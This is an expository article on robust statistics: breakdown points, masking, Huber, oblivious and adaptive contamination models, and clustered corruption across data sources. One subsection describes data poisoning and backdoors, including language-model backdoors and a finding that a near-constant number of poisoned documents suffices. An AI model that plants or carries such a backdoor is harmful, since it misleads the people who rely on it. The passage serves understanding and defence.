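# Robust estimation and outlier removal when corrupted data come in correlated clusters

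## What contamination, breakdown and masking mean

Robust statistics studies how to get sound estimates from data that are partly wrong. The wrong values may come from a slipped decimal point, a failing instrument, a second population that nobody meant to sample, or a person who wants the analysis to fail. Cerioli, Atkinson and Riani (2011), in *Some Perspectives on Multivariate Outlier Detection*, trace the problem to Thucydides, who describes the besieged Plataeans of 428 BC discarding extreme measurements when they estimated the height of the wall around their city. The modern theory dates from the 1960s, and its simplest illustrations use one stray value. Groups of wrong points from a single source or attacker cause more trouble, and the usual tools for spotting outliers often miss them.

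An outlier lies far from the pattern of the majority, but it may be a correct measurement of something unusual. A corrupted point has a wrong value. Some corrupted points are outliers, but others lie in the middle of the good data.

### Contamination and breakdown

If m of the n observations in a dataset are corrupted, the contamination fraction ε is m/n. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (Hubert, Rousseeuw and Van Aelst, 2008) repeats an older textbook's judgement that a contamination fraction of ten per cent is quite common.

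How much contamination can an estimator stand? Frank Hampel introduced the breakdown point in 1968 to measure this, and David Donoho and Peter Huber published the version for finite samples in 1983. Start from a sample X and an estimator T. Replace any m of the points with any values whatever, and call the altered sample X′. If some choice of replacements can carry T(X′) as far as one likes from T(X), then m bad points are enough to break the estimator. The finite-sample replacement breakdown point is the smallest share for which this happens:

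ε\*(T, X) = min { m/n : sup ‖T(X′) − T(X)‖ = ∞ }

The supremum is the largest value over all X′ that differ from X in at most m points, or the limit of ever larger values if there is no largest.

*Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) uses five measurements of one length: 6.27, 6.34, 6.25, 6.31 and 6.28. Their mean is 6.29 and their median is 6.28. If someone types 63.1 instead of 6.31, the mean jumps to 17.65, and a larger error could push it up without limit. A single bad point can therefore break the mean of a sample of any size n, so the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

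The median stays at 6.28. A second bad value cannot break it either, because the middle of the five values still falls within the range of the three good ones. With three huge bad values, the middle value is itself bad, so the median's breakdown point here is 3/5. Davies and Gather (2007), in *The Breakdown Point*, give the general formula as (n+1)/2, rounded down, divided by n, which is about one half for large samples. Some works, including *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019), instead use the largest share of bad values that does not break the estimator, which is 2/5 for this median.

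One half is also the highest breakdown point possible for any translation-equivariant estimator of a centre, meaning one whose estimate moves along with the data when all the data shift. A sample in *Breakdown and Groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) consists of the values 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 and a cluster of the same three values shifted by a large amount λ. The median of the six is 1.55 + λ/2, which grows without limit as λ grows. Other translation-equivariant estimators also break down, because each half of the sample is a shifted copy of the other and nothing in the numbers shows which half is good. Without translation equivariance, a high breakdown point is easy to achieve. For example, a rule that always returns 7 never breaks down.

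An estimate of spread can break down by growing without bound, as the standard deviation does when one value goes to infinity, or by collapsing to zero. Davies and Gather (2007) give an example of collapse using the median absolute deviation, the median of the distances from each point to the sample median. In their sample of eleven values, five equal 1.3. Changing one other value to 1.3 makes six identical, so the estimated spread drops to zero. In a sample without repeated values, this would take five changes. A robust estimator's breakdown point can therefore depend on the data, and bad points that pile up on one spot can do damage without being extreme.

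### Maximum bias

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of contaminated data that can make an estimator's error arbitrarily large. Below that fraction the error is bounded, but it can still be large enough to make a conclusion wrong. The maximum bias is the largest error that a given fraction of contamination below the breakdown point can cause.

For the five length measurements, replacing one value can move the median by at most 0.03, from 6.28 to 6.31. Replacing two can move it by 0.06, and replacing three can move it anywhere. The first two shifts are small because the good values lie close together. For a larger, more typical dataset, suppose the good data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a fraction ε of all the data lies far to the right. The median t then solves (1 − ε)Φ(t) = 1/2, where Φ(t) is the share of good data below t.

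| Contamination fraction ε | Error of the median, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 0.49 | 2.06 |

Contamination of 25 per cent is only half of what it takes to break down the median, but the error it causes is already large. Chance alone would typically move the median of a thousand clean observations by about 0.04, and the error from contamination is roughly eleven times that. Collecting more data at the same contamination fraction shrinks the chance error but does not reduce the bias.

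Ke and Avella Medina (2026) call the classical breakdown point pessimistic by construction. In *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, they instead count how many observations must change before the estimate moves by a fixed amount η that matters in practice. For the five lengths and η = 0.05, that number is two, while full breakdown takes three. In their simulations with a thousand observations, heavier-tailed samples tended to give larger shifts at the same contamination level, a difference that the classical breakdown point cannot reflect.

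The position of the outliers also matters. *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) compares line-fitting methods that can't be ranked by breakdown point, because all of them have a breakdown point of 50 per cent in large samples. It describes a simulation in which a compact group of outliers is moved around the true line, and the line is estimated by least trimmed squares, a method that fits only the points with the smallest squared errors. The group causes almost no bias when it is close to the line, and the method easily discounts it when it is far away. Appreciable errors occur at intermediate distances, where the outliers are close enough to be mistaken for good data but far enough away to distort the fit.

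### Distance from the centre

With one variable, "far out" can simply mean many standard deviations from the mean. With two or more it has to take account of shape. A person 190 cm tall and a person weighing 50 kg are each unremarkable, but someone who is both is unusual. The Mahalanobis distance handles this by measuring distance from a centre in units of the data's spread in each direction:

MD(x) = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

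Here x is a data point, μ is the centre and Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of each variable's variance and each pair's covariance. With a single variable, the formula reduces to the number of standard deviations from the mean. If the good data are normal, the squared distances approximately follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are variables. Analysts commonly flag any point whose squared distance exceeds the 97.5 per cent quantile, which about one good point in forty will do by chance. For two variables, that cutoff is a distance of 2.72.

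The trouble lies in μ and Σ. An analyst who computes them from the whole dataset computes them partly from the outliers.

### Masking and swamping

Suppose there are twelve good points: (0, 4), (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1), (−2, 0), (2, 0), (−2, −1), (−1, −1), (0, −1), (1, −1), (2, −1) and (0, −2). Their centre is (0, 0). The most remote point is (0, 4), at a Mahalanobis distance of 2.51, which is below the cutoff.

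In the first case, we add a single outlier at (10, 0). Its distance, measured with the mean and covariance of all thirteen points, is 3.02, so the rule flags it. The rule flags none of the good points. In the second case, we instead add four outliers grouped around the same spot, at (9, 0), (11, 0), (10, 1) and (10, −1).

| Data | Distance of the outliers | Distance of the good point (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
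| Twelve good points | none present | 2.51 |
| With one outlier | 3.02 (flagged) | 2.63 |
| With four outliers together | 1.40 to 1.83 (missed) | 2.88 (flagged) |

The rule now flags only one of the sixteen points, the good point (0, 4). The four outliers have pulled the centre to (2.5, 0) and raised the horizontal variance from 1.82 to 21.47, so their scaled distances from the centre fall below the cutoff. Measured against the twelve good points alone, all four lie more than 6.6 units out. This is called masking, where outliers distort the estimates so much that they no longer look like outliers. The four also have little vertical spread, so adding them lowers the vertical variance from 2.55 to 2.00 and pushes (0, 4) past the cutoff. When the distortion makes good points look like outliers in this way, it is called swamping.

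Checking the points one at a time can fail when there are several outliers. *Outliagnostics* (2019) notes that a lone outlier is relatively easy to detect by leaving it out, and in the example its distance is 7.42 when measured against the twelve remaining points. With four outliers, leaving out any one of them keeps the other three in the estimates, and the omitted point's distance never exceeds 2.17. Moving the whole group farther away does not make the outliers easier to detect, because the variance grows along with the distance.

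Even a single outlier can be masked. In the five length measurements, the value 63.1 lies only 1.79 standard deviations from the mean, short of the 2.5 that Rousseeuw and Hubert use as a cutoff, because in so small a sample one value dominates both the mean and the standard deviation. In larger samples, it matters whether the outliers are grouped. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) ran outlier tests on 2,000 simulated samples in each of three situations, with one outlier, several dispersed outliers, or several clustered ones. Masking was worse when the large values were densely clustered. Swamping occurred even with one large outlier, because the tests judged a whole block of the largest values at once, so the outlier caused good values in the block to be flagged too.

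The same thing happens with measured data. Rousseeuw and Hubert plot the body weight and brain weight of 28 animal species on logarithmic scales. Three of the species are dinosaurs, with heavy bodies and small brains, and they stretch the classical ellipse so far that they end up near its edge. *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) plots two chemical constituents of 59 Italian wines. Classical distances suggest three mild outliers, while robust distances reveal eight. The outliers also produced a spurious correlation of −0.37 between the two constituents; the robust estimate was 0.10, close to zero.

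Both analyses computed robust distances with the Mahalanobis formula, but replaced the ordinary mean and covariance with estimates from the minimum covariance determinant, which uses only the most compact subset containing at least half the data. Hubert and colleagues consider robust estimation and outlier detection essentially the same problem, because solving either one also solves the other. They prefer to start with estimation because they think it is easier to find enough good points than to find every bad one.

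Swamping also causes practical problems. Cerioli and colleagues describe anti-fraud work on European Union trade data, with hundreds of transactions to inspect in each of thousands of markets. At that scale, even a modest rate of false alarms makes serious investigation impossible.

### What "correlated clusters" covers

Corruptions are correlated when an analyst who learns that one point is bad, or where it lies, also learns something about the others. This is different from correlation between variables, such as height and weight. A "cluster of outliers" can mean points that come from one source, points that lie in one place, or points that somebody planned together.

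A factory dataset in Hubert and colleagues shows how outliers can share a source. Philips measured nine characteristics of 677 metal parts from a new production line. Classical distances showed a few isolated outliers, while robust distances showed a strongly deviating run from part 491 to part 565, about 11 per cent of the total. The company's engineers then investigated the cause. The parts in this run are linked by coming from the same stretch of production. Their large distances do not by themselves prove that they resemble one another, since points can lie equally far from a centre in different directions.

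The dinosaurs, by contrast, lie close together but share no faulty source, since they are correct measurements of three separate species. An attacker can also plant points that are strongly dependent on one another but hard to detect. If the points are spread across the data, a method that looks for dense groups may find nothing, and if they are sent through many accounts, a method that compares sources may fail. Mathematical models of contamination differ in how much of this dependence they allow.

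### Poisoning, backdoors and sanitization

In machine learning, corrupting training data on purpose to change what a model learns is called poisoning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes availability attacks, which degrade a model on all inputs, from attacks that change its behaviour only on inputs the attacker has chosen. The second kind includes the backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when an input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. An availability attack usually shows up in routine accuracy figures, but *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a backdoored model keeps its accuracy on clean inputs. Some attacks don't need a fixed signal. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes language-model attacks that a whole topic or type of situation sets off. The defence closest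 to classical outlier removal is sanitization, which deletes suspicious training examples before training. NIST reports that it works better when the poison makes up a relatively large share of the data and less well against stealthy attacks.

A small contamination fraction therefore gives little reassurance. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that such models process). They found that planting a backdoor took nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every dataset size, even though their share of the largest dataset was about a fortieth of their share of the smallest.

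## Whether guarantees survive when outliers depend on one another

An estimator keeps its breakdown point when the outliers come in a cluster, because the definition that Davies and Gather use lets the replaced points take any values, including independent errors, copies of one bad reading and values coordinated by an attacker. A median therefore stays bounded with 40 per cent outliers, however they are related. This guarantee covers dependence among the outliers only. Genton and Lucas (2003) warn in *Comprehensive definitions of breakdown points for independent and dependent observations* that the usual definitions typically fail when the good observations depend on each other, as in a time series.

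Maximum bias is also a worst-case measure, so it covers dependent outliers. But it doesn't show how much the bias depends on the arrangement of the outliers when their fraction is below the breakdown point.

### Outliers on one side and on both

Outliers far to the right move the median of normal data by Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))) standard deviations, which gives the errors of 0.14 at ε = 0.1 and 0.97 at ε = 0.4 in the earlier table. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, notes that contamination on one side is the worst case for the median. If equal numbers of outliers lie far out on the left and on the right, the median of the whole sample is exactly the median of the good points. If a share s of the far-out outliers is on the right and the rest are on the left, the median t solves (1 − ε)Φ(t) + ε(1 − s) = 1/2.

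| Share of outliers on the right | Shift at ε = 0.1 | Shift at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| 100% | 0.14 | 0.97 |

Dependence matters because it can put outliers on the same side of the data. Suppose a sample contains 900 standard normal points and 100 outliers, and a separate coin toss sends each outlier far left or far right. The outliers will typically split about 55 to 45, which moves the median by about 0.014. If a single toss sends all 100 the same way, the median moves by about 0.14, even though each outlier is still equally likely to go left or right.

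But dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. A hundred independent draws from a distribution that lies entirely on the right also shift the median by 0.14. Outliers placed in pairs, one on each side of the median, don't shift it, even though they depend on each other completely.

Bad points that scatter around the right value are far less of a problem. *Entangled Mean Estimation in High-Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) studies normal observations that all share the true mean, but only a fraction of them have a bounded spread. The rest, possibly the majority, may be arbitrarily noisy. If the fraction with bounded spread is fixed, the error still shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size, because the errors of the noisy points have no common direction.

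A cluster can do damage in more ways when the data have several dimensions. Tukey's median generalises the ordinary median to such data by choosing the point that maximises the smallest share of observations in any half-space containing it. *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings* (2025) gives its maximum bias on normal data in two or more dimensions as Φ⁻¹((1 + ε)/(2(1 − ε))), a formula due to Chen and Tyler, and examines how this bias enters the estimator's error bound. The bias is 0.28 at ε = 0.1, twice the one-dimensional figure, rises to 0.97 at ε = 0.25, and becomes infinite at ε = 1/3.

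### Huber, oblivious and adaptive contamination

Theorists describe contamination as the work of an imagined adversary who knows the analyst's method and the true distribution and does as much harm as the rules allow. A guarantee against this adversary also holds when a faulty machine produces the same data. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) sets out three versions of the rules.

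Under Huber contamination, the adversary picks one bad distribution in advance. Each observation then comes from the good distribution with probability 1 − ε and from the bad one with probability ε, independently of the others. The bad distribution can be a single point, so the outliers can form a very tight cluster. They cannot be coordinated beyond that, because they are drawn independently once the bad distribution is fixed.

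Under oblivious contamination, the adversary chooses all εn bad values before the good sample is drawn. These values can follow any joint pattern, such as matched pairs or a grid, but they cannot depend on the good data.

Under adaptive contamination, also called strong contamination, the adversary sees the whole good sample, then chooses which εn of its n points to replace and what to put in their place. The bad points can therefore depend on one another and on the good points. The remaining good points are no longer a random sample, because the adversary chose which ones to discard.

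An adaptive adversary can shift the median by replacing points from the right half of the data with points far to the left, so the median t solves Φ(t) + ε = 1/2.

| Model | Can bad points depend on one another? | Can they depend on the good sample? | Largest shift of the median at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | Only through their shared distribution | No | 0.14 |
| Oblivious | Yes, in any way | No | 0.14 |
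| Adaptive | Yes, in any way | Yes | 0.25 |

Authors use "oblivious" differently, so a guarantee against "oblivious outliers" is hard to interpret without checking the definition. In *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries*, Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) apply the word to an adversary who alters the distribution before the sample is drawn independently from it. If the adversary can only add points, this is Huber's model. In regression, the word can refer to an even weaker adversary. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) studies a model in which the error can shrink to zero even when most of the observations are outliers.

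Blanc and colleagues attribute the difference between their two kinds of adversary to the order of two conditions. A method withstands an oblivious adversary if, for every allowed corruption, it succeeds on most samples. It withstands an adaptive adversary if, on most samples, it succeeds against every allowed corruption at once. Their simplest example is a rule that tosses a fair coin many times and accepts if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An adversary who can only bias the coin has almost no influence on the outcome. An adversary who sees the tosses can force acceptance by changing at most fifty of them, or prevent it by changing just one.

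Nobody would use that rule, but a standard tool has the same weakness. Blanc and colleagues cite earlier work on a procedure based on the Lasso, a regression method that selects a few relevant variables from many. In some settings, the procedure picks the right variables when the added points are oblivious but often picks the wrong ones when they are adaptive.

### Estimating a mean and testing it

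Whether contamination is oblivious or adaptive hardly matters for estimating the mean of normal data. Suppose there are d uncorrelated variables, each with variance 1, and the analyst wants the estimated mean to be within a distance α of the true one, where α is larger than the error that the contamination makes unavoidable. Canonne and colleagues note that this takes on the order of d/α² observations under either kind of contamination, the same order as with clean data. Constant factors can still differ, as with the gap between 0.14 and 0.25 for the median.

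Testing is different. Here the analyst only wants to know whether the mean is zero or at least α away from zero. On clean data this takes about √d/α² observations, far fewer than estimation when d is large, and the test is simple: add up all the observations and check whether the sum is longer than chance would make it. Canonne and colleagues prove that with contamination the required sample size, up to logarithmic factors, is

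oblivious: max{ √d/α², dε³/α⁴, min( d^(2/3) ε^(2/3) / α^(8/3), dε/α² ) }

adaptive: max{ √d/α², dε²/α⁴ }

In both formulas, d is the number of variables, α is the smallest shift in the mean that the test must detect, and ε is the contamination fraction, which must be somewhat smaller than α. The adaptive formula follows from earlier work by Shyam Narayanan, one of the coauthors; the oblivious formula was new. The test requires the √d/α² term even on clean data, and robustness adds the other terms. The table uses α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 and drops all constants and logarithms, so only the comparison between rows is meaningful.

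| Task | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Test, clean data | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Test, oblivious contamination | 10,000 | 215,000 |
| Test, adaptive contamination | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Estimation, either kind | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

Knowing the sample helps the adversary only when ε exceeds roughly α divided by the fourth root of d.

Seeing the sample helps the adversary because the test uses the length of the total, the sum of the good points plus the sum of the bad ones, and this length depends on how closely the two sums align. If the bad points are fixed in advance, the random part of the good sum points in an unpredictable direction, and in d dimensions its correlation with any fixed direction is only about 1/√d. An adaptive adversary can see the direction of the good sum and line the bad points up with it or against it. This advantage doesn't come from the power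 to delete good points, since the adaptive lower bound also holds for an adversary who can only add points.

An oblivious adversary who knows the true displacement can still try to cancel it by planting points shifted slightly in the opposite direction. These points increase the data's variance along the direction of the sum, so the test by Canonne and colleagues checks that variance as well as the sum's length.

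The analyst can also create dependence. Deleting suspicious points after looking at the whole sample makes the surviving good points depend on the bad ones, which removes the advantage of facing an oblivious adversary. Canonne and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sample at random, working out the deletion rule on one part and applying it to the other. With high probability the rule deletes no good points from the second part, so it adds no dependence between the good points there and the bad ones.

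Finding the right deletion rule requires an exhaustive search, which takes too long at any realistic size. Canonne and colleagues also give a fast algorithm, with running time quadratic in the size of the input, but it needs the larger, adaptive sample size. They show that no test based on low-degree polynomials of the data, a broad class, can work with a substantially smaller sample, even under Huber contamination. An earlier reduction from a problem that computer scientists believe to be hard supports the same conclusion. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that all fast algorithms need the larger sample. If they do, an analyst who needs an answer in reasonable time must collect enough data to handle adaptive contamination, whether or not it occurs.

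Canonne and colleagues conjecture that testing is harder under oblivious contamination than under Huber contamination, but the question is open. If they are right, dependence among the bad points in itself makes this testing problem harder.

### Random subsampling

A method that is safe only when the adversary cannot see the sample can often be repaired with a simple trick: collect more data than the method needs, and run it on a random part. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that this works for every method and for a very wide range of corruptions. If the original method uses n observations, it is enough to collect

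m = O( n⁴ (ln K)² / τ⁴ )

and to draw n of them at random without replacement. K is the number of different values into which the adversary could turn any one point. It is two when the adversary can only keep a point or delete it. τ is the tolerance, meaning the largest permitted difference between the probability of any outcome under the adaptive adversary and under the oblivious one. Oblivious here means independent draws from an altered distribution. Canonne's oblivious adversary, who plans the bad points together but blindly, lies between the two extremes, and the result covers that case too.

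An extreme case shows why it works. Suppose the good data are fair coin tosses recorded as 0 and 1, and the adversary can change up to half of them. After seeing the tosses, the adversary flips whichever value is rarer, so the dataset becomes all zeros or all ones and every observation determines every other. Any subsample then looks exactly like a coin toss between two oblivious corruptions, one that always gives 0 and one that always gives 1, rather than independent draws from one fixed distribution that covers both outcomes. A method that is safe against each of these corruptions is safe against the mixture. The hard part of the proof is showing that, after subsampling, every adaptive corruption is close to some such mixture.

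Subsampling prevents the adversary from tailoring bad points to the particular good points the method will use, but it does not lower the contamination fraction. A cluster that makes up 10 per cent of the data still makes up about 10 per cent of the subsample and biases the median as much as before.

The bound is also far too large to be practical. With n = 100, K = 2 and τ = 0.1, it requires about 5 × 10¹¹ observations, before accounting for the unknown constant. Blanc and Valiant nevertheless advise practitioners who cannot tell which model fits their data to try subsampling. This is reasonable as an easy experiment, but it doesn't provide the guarantee.

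Some methods need no modification. Blanc and colleagues had already shown in 2022 that statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through estimated averages, behave almost the same under both kinds of adversary. As far as they knew, every algorithm that then had a proven guarantee against adversarial noise could be written in this form.

Some of the extra data is unavoidable. In the testing problem above, for suitable parameters, n observations suffice under oblivious additions, but about n^(4/3) are necessary under adaptive ones. Blanc and Valiant give an example with a larger gap. The task is to estimate, to within a constant factor, the size of an unknown subset of N possible values from observations drawn uniformly from that subset. About √N observations are enough under oblivious deletions, but about N are needed under adaptive ones. This is because the subset's size can be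 estimated from the repeated values in a small sample, and an adversary who sees the sample can delete the repeats.

They also show that subsampling needs a larger starting sample as K grows, though only logarithmically. For continuous measurements K is infinite, and the theorem applies only after rounding the data to a fixed number of digits. Computers round anyway, so this limit matters only in theory. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) shows that the equivalence, which holds for finite domains, can fail on infinite ones. It gives a family of distributions that an analyst can learn from finitely many observations under oblivious additions. Under adaptive additions no amount of data is enough, even if the permitted error is any fixed multiple of the contamination fraction. When deleting certain points from a sample of one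 distribution would make it look like a sample from another, the adversary instead adds such points to the sample from the other. Lechner and colleagues call the problem "somewhat contrived", and Blanc and Valiant cite it in the current version of their paper.

Canonne and colleagues suggest that keeping training data secret could partly defend against data poisoning, since an attacker who cannot see the data is at best oblivious. Blanc and Valiant conclude instead that private data are not much more robust than public data. Both conclusions follow from the mathematics, but they differ on whether a polynomial factor in the sample size matters much, which it does for someone who cannot collect more data.

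### Outliers that are displaced copies of the good data

Under all three models, some error remains no matter how much data is collected. *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* (2024) gives the squared error of the median under Huber contamination as σ²(1/n + ε²), up to a constant, for ε below one fifth, where σ is the standard deviation of the good data. No estimator achieves a better order. At ε = 0.1, the second term exceeds the first once there are more than 100 observations.

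The error has a floor because contamination can make two different distributions produce the same data. For example, if two normal distributions have standard deviation 1 and centres 0.28 apart, an adversary with 10 per cent contamination can add outliers to each that make the two mixtures identical. Any estimate of the centre must then be wrong by at least 0.14 for one of them, which equals the median's worst-case error.

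Getting below the floor requires assuming something about the outliers. Under mean-shift contamination, good observations have the form μ + y and outliers the form z + y, where the noise y always comes from the same known distribution and z may be anything. These are the shift outliers of classical statistics. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2025) lets the adversary choose all the values of z jointly and in advance, so the outliers can all sit around one false centre, although their noise must still be independent.

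Clustering on this scale no longer prevents the error from shrinking to zero, provided that the noise has a suitable shape. The observed distribution is the distribution of the centres convolved with that of the noise. An analyst who knows the noise distribution can therefore recover the distribution of the centres by dividing the Fourier transform of the observed distribution by that of the noise. The recovered distribution has a spike at μ that holds more than half of the weight.

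The cost depends on how badly the noise blurs fine detail. Normal noise damps high frequencies extremely fast, so the division amplifies sampling error enormously. Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, damps them slowly. Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms*, give an algorithm whose sample size and running time are polynomial in d and in one over the target error for Laplace noise. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, extend the analysis to general noise distributions. In one dimension, for a target error η, they find these sufficient sample sizes, up to constants and logarithms:

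| Noise | Observations sufficient for error η | Effect of halving η |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | exp( O((ε/η)²) ) | The exponent quadruples |
| Laplace | ε²/η⁴ | 16 times the data |
| Uniform on an interval | 1/η | Twice the data |

Normal noise requires an exponentially large sample. For the other two, the proven lower bounds are much smaller than the sample sizes known to suffice, so the exact requirement is unknown. For some noise distributions, consistent estimation is impossible. One has a density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))², whose Fourier transform is zero beyond a certain frequency. A small shift in the mean shows up only at the missing frequencies, so the adversary can hide it completely.

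For normal data in d dimensions, earlier estimators that could reach any accuracy took time exponential in d. The 2025 algorithm takes time polynomial in d and the sample size. It repeatedly discards directions in which the mean has almost no component, then searches the small space that is left. It tolerates up to 49 per cent contamination and does not require the fraction as an input. For an error of η standard deviations, it needs about d/η² + 2^(O(1/η²)) observations. The second term limits the algorithm's practical use. If the constant in the exponent were 1, that term would be 16 for an error of half a standard deviation and about 10³⁰ for an error of a tenth.

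### Which assumption to make

Adaptive contamination is the sensible default assumption for estimating a centre, because it does not increase the order of the required sample size. An analyst who wrongly assumes Huber contamination will report a bias of 0.14 for the median when the true bias may be 0.25, an error worth avoiding but rarely serious enough to invalidate the analysis.

In high-dimensional testing, assuming a weaker form of corruption could reduce the amount of data needed, but so far only tests that require too much computation to be practical achieve this reduction. Underestimating the corruption is also riskier here, because a test can fail completely when the outliers align with the sum of the uncorrupted points.

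Assuming mean-shift contamination requires a specific justification. Kalavasis and colleagues offer two: the corruption may happen before measurement noise is added, or the data may be thousands of test statistics, most of which follow one common distribution while a minority are displaced. The assumption does not fit a stuck sensor that repeats one value or an attacker who can write any number into the file. If the assumption is false, the error again has a floor of order ε, and the analyst gets no warning because the estimate will still look more precise as data are added.

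The contamination fraction ε is also an assumption, and getting it wrong can do more harm than getting the dependence wrong. Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, study the choice between two known distributions. The best robust test limits how much any single observation can count, with limits set by ε. In this problem, adaptive contamination is no harder, up to a constant factor in the data, than oblivious contamination with a slightly larger ε. But the paper gives examples of distributions on just three values for which a tiny underestimate of ε makes the test's two error probabilities sum to nearly one as the sample grows, which is no better than ignoring the data. An overestimate keeps the test valid but can multiply the required sample size by a power of that size, although the sample size hardly changes when contamination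 is small enough relative to the difference between the two distributions. These examples are specially built, but they are still a reason to err on the high side, especially when ε comes from a rate of isolated errors and whole batches could fail together.

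## Counting corrupted points, sources or stretches of time

A contamination fraction depends on what the analyst counts. Suppose ten sensors record 100 readings each, with 20 numbers per reading, for a total of 1,000 rows and 20,000 cells. In one case, a single channel of one sensor fails for 50 readings, which produces 50 bad cells. In another, there are also 50 bad cells, but each of the ten sensors has one in five of its readings.

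| Unit counted | 50 bad cells in one sensor | Five bad cells in each sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Rows | 5% | 5% |
| Sensors | 10% | 100% |

A method that treats each row as one observation and has a breakdown point of one half is safe whether one sensor fails or every sensor contains some corrupted rows. A method that treats each sensor as one observation has a guarantee only in the first case.

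### Corruption that strikes whole sources

When corruption happens at random, clustering changes the chance of reaching the breakdown point but not the breakdown point itself. The median of 1,000 points breaks down once 500 are bad. If each point goes bad independently with probability 0.3, the number of bad points almost always lies between 250 and 350, and the chance that it reaches 500 is below 10⁻³⁸.

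Now suppose the points come from ten sources of 100 points each, and each source is independently either entirely corrupted, with probability 0.3, or clean. The expected number of corrupted points is still 300, but there is about a 15 per cent chance that at least five sources are corrupted, which is enough to make the median arbitrarily wrong.

| Number of sources | Points in each | Chance that at least half the points are bad |
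|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | below 10⁻³⁸ |
| 100 | 10 | 0.002% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.24% |
| 20 | 50 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 100 | 15% |

Clustering also affects the median's error when the median does not break down. With independent corruption, the corrupted fraction stays near 0.3, and outliers far to one side shift the median of normal data by about 0.57 standard deviations. With ten sources, at least four are corrupted in 35 per cent of datasets, which shifts the median by 0.97 standard deviations or more, but about 3 per cent of datasets contain no corruption.

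Clustering makes the median less likely to break down when most of the data are expected to be corrupted. If each point is corrupted independently with probability 0.6, the median almost always breaks down. If the points instead come from ten sources, each corrupted with that probability, fewer than five sources are corrupted in 17 per cent of datasets, and the median does not break down in those datasets.

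Real sources are rarely all good or all bad. Let F be the fraction of n points that are bad, p the probability that any given point is bad, k the number of points in each source, and ρ the correlation between the good-or-bad status of two points from the same source. If different sources are independent, then

Var(F) = (p(1 − p)/n) · (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

To see why, we can score each point 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is good, so that F is the average score. Each score has variance p(1 − p). It also has covariance ρp(1 − p) with each of the k − 1 other scores from its source, and zero covariance with the rest. Adding these terms and dividing by n² gives the formula.

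With p = 0.3, n = 1,000 and k = 100, the standard deviation of F is 0.014 when ρ = 0 and 0.145 when ρ = 1. A correlation of just 0.1 raises it to 0.048, the same as with 92 independent points. A correlation this small is hard to notice, because finding one bad reading raises the probability that another reading from the same source is bad only from 0.30 to 0.37. The formula gives the spread of F but not the exact probability that F exceeds one half, which also depends on how the failures are distributed within sources.

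### Choosing the unit

The natural unit for counting corruption is the group of data that one cause can corrupt together. If sensors fail separately, each sensor is a unit. But if five of ten sensors run the same firmware and a faulty update would ruin all five, an analyst who counts sensors as independent will underestimate the risk. When corruption is deliberate, the useful unit is whatever the attacker has to obtain. That may be an account if the attacker must register one to contribute data, or a single entry if the attacker can slip entries into other people's contributions.

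One wrong number makes a whole unit count as bad, so larger units waste more data. They also leave fewer units to form a majority. Smaller units reduce both problems but make it easier to assume independence where there is none.

The estimator also has to work in the unit chosen for counting corruption. Suppose one source supplies 550 points and nine others supply 50 each. If the large source is bad, the median of all 1,000 points breaks down, but the median of the ten source averages does not, because only one of the ten is bad. If five of the small sources are bad instead, the pooled median holds because only a quarter of the points are bad, but the median of the source averages breaks down because half of them are bad. Counting sources therefore protects better than counting points against one large bad source, but worse against many small ones.

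### Medians of block means

The median of means is a common way to count corrupted data in groups. The analyst splits the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. Averaging uses the good data efficiently, and the median limits the effect of a few corrupted averages.

If 1,000 points are split into 50 blocks of 20, a single extreme value can ruin a block's average, so 25 bad points in 25 different blocks are enough for breakdown. Thirty bad points can spoil up to 30 blocks if they are spread out, but only two if they fill one block before entering the next. Reaching 25 blocks would take 481 bad points packed this way.

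This advantage depends on the blocks following the clusters. If the analyst shuffles the data first, 30 bad points land in about 23 different blocks on average, and about one shuffle in five spreads them over 25 or more. An analyst who suspects that neighbouring records fail together should keep them in the same block.

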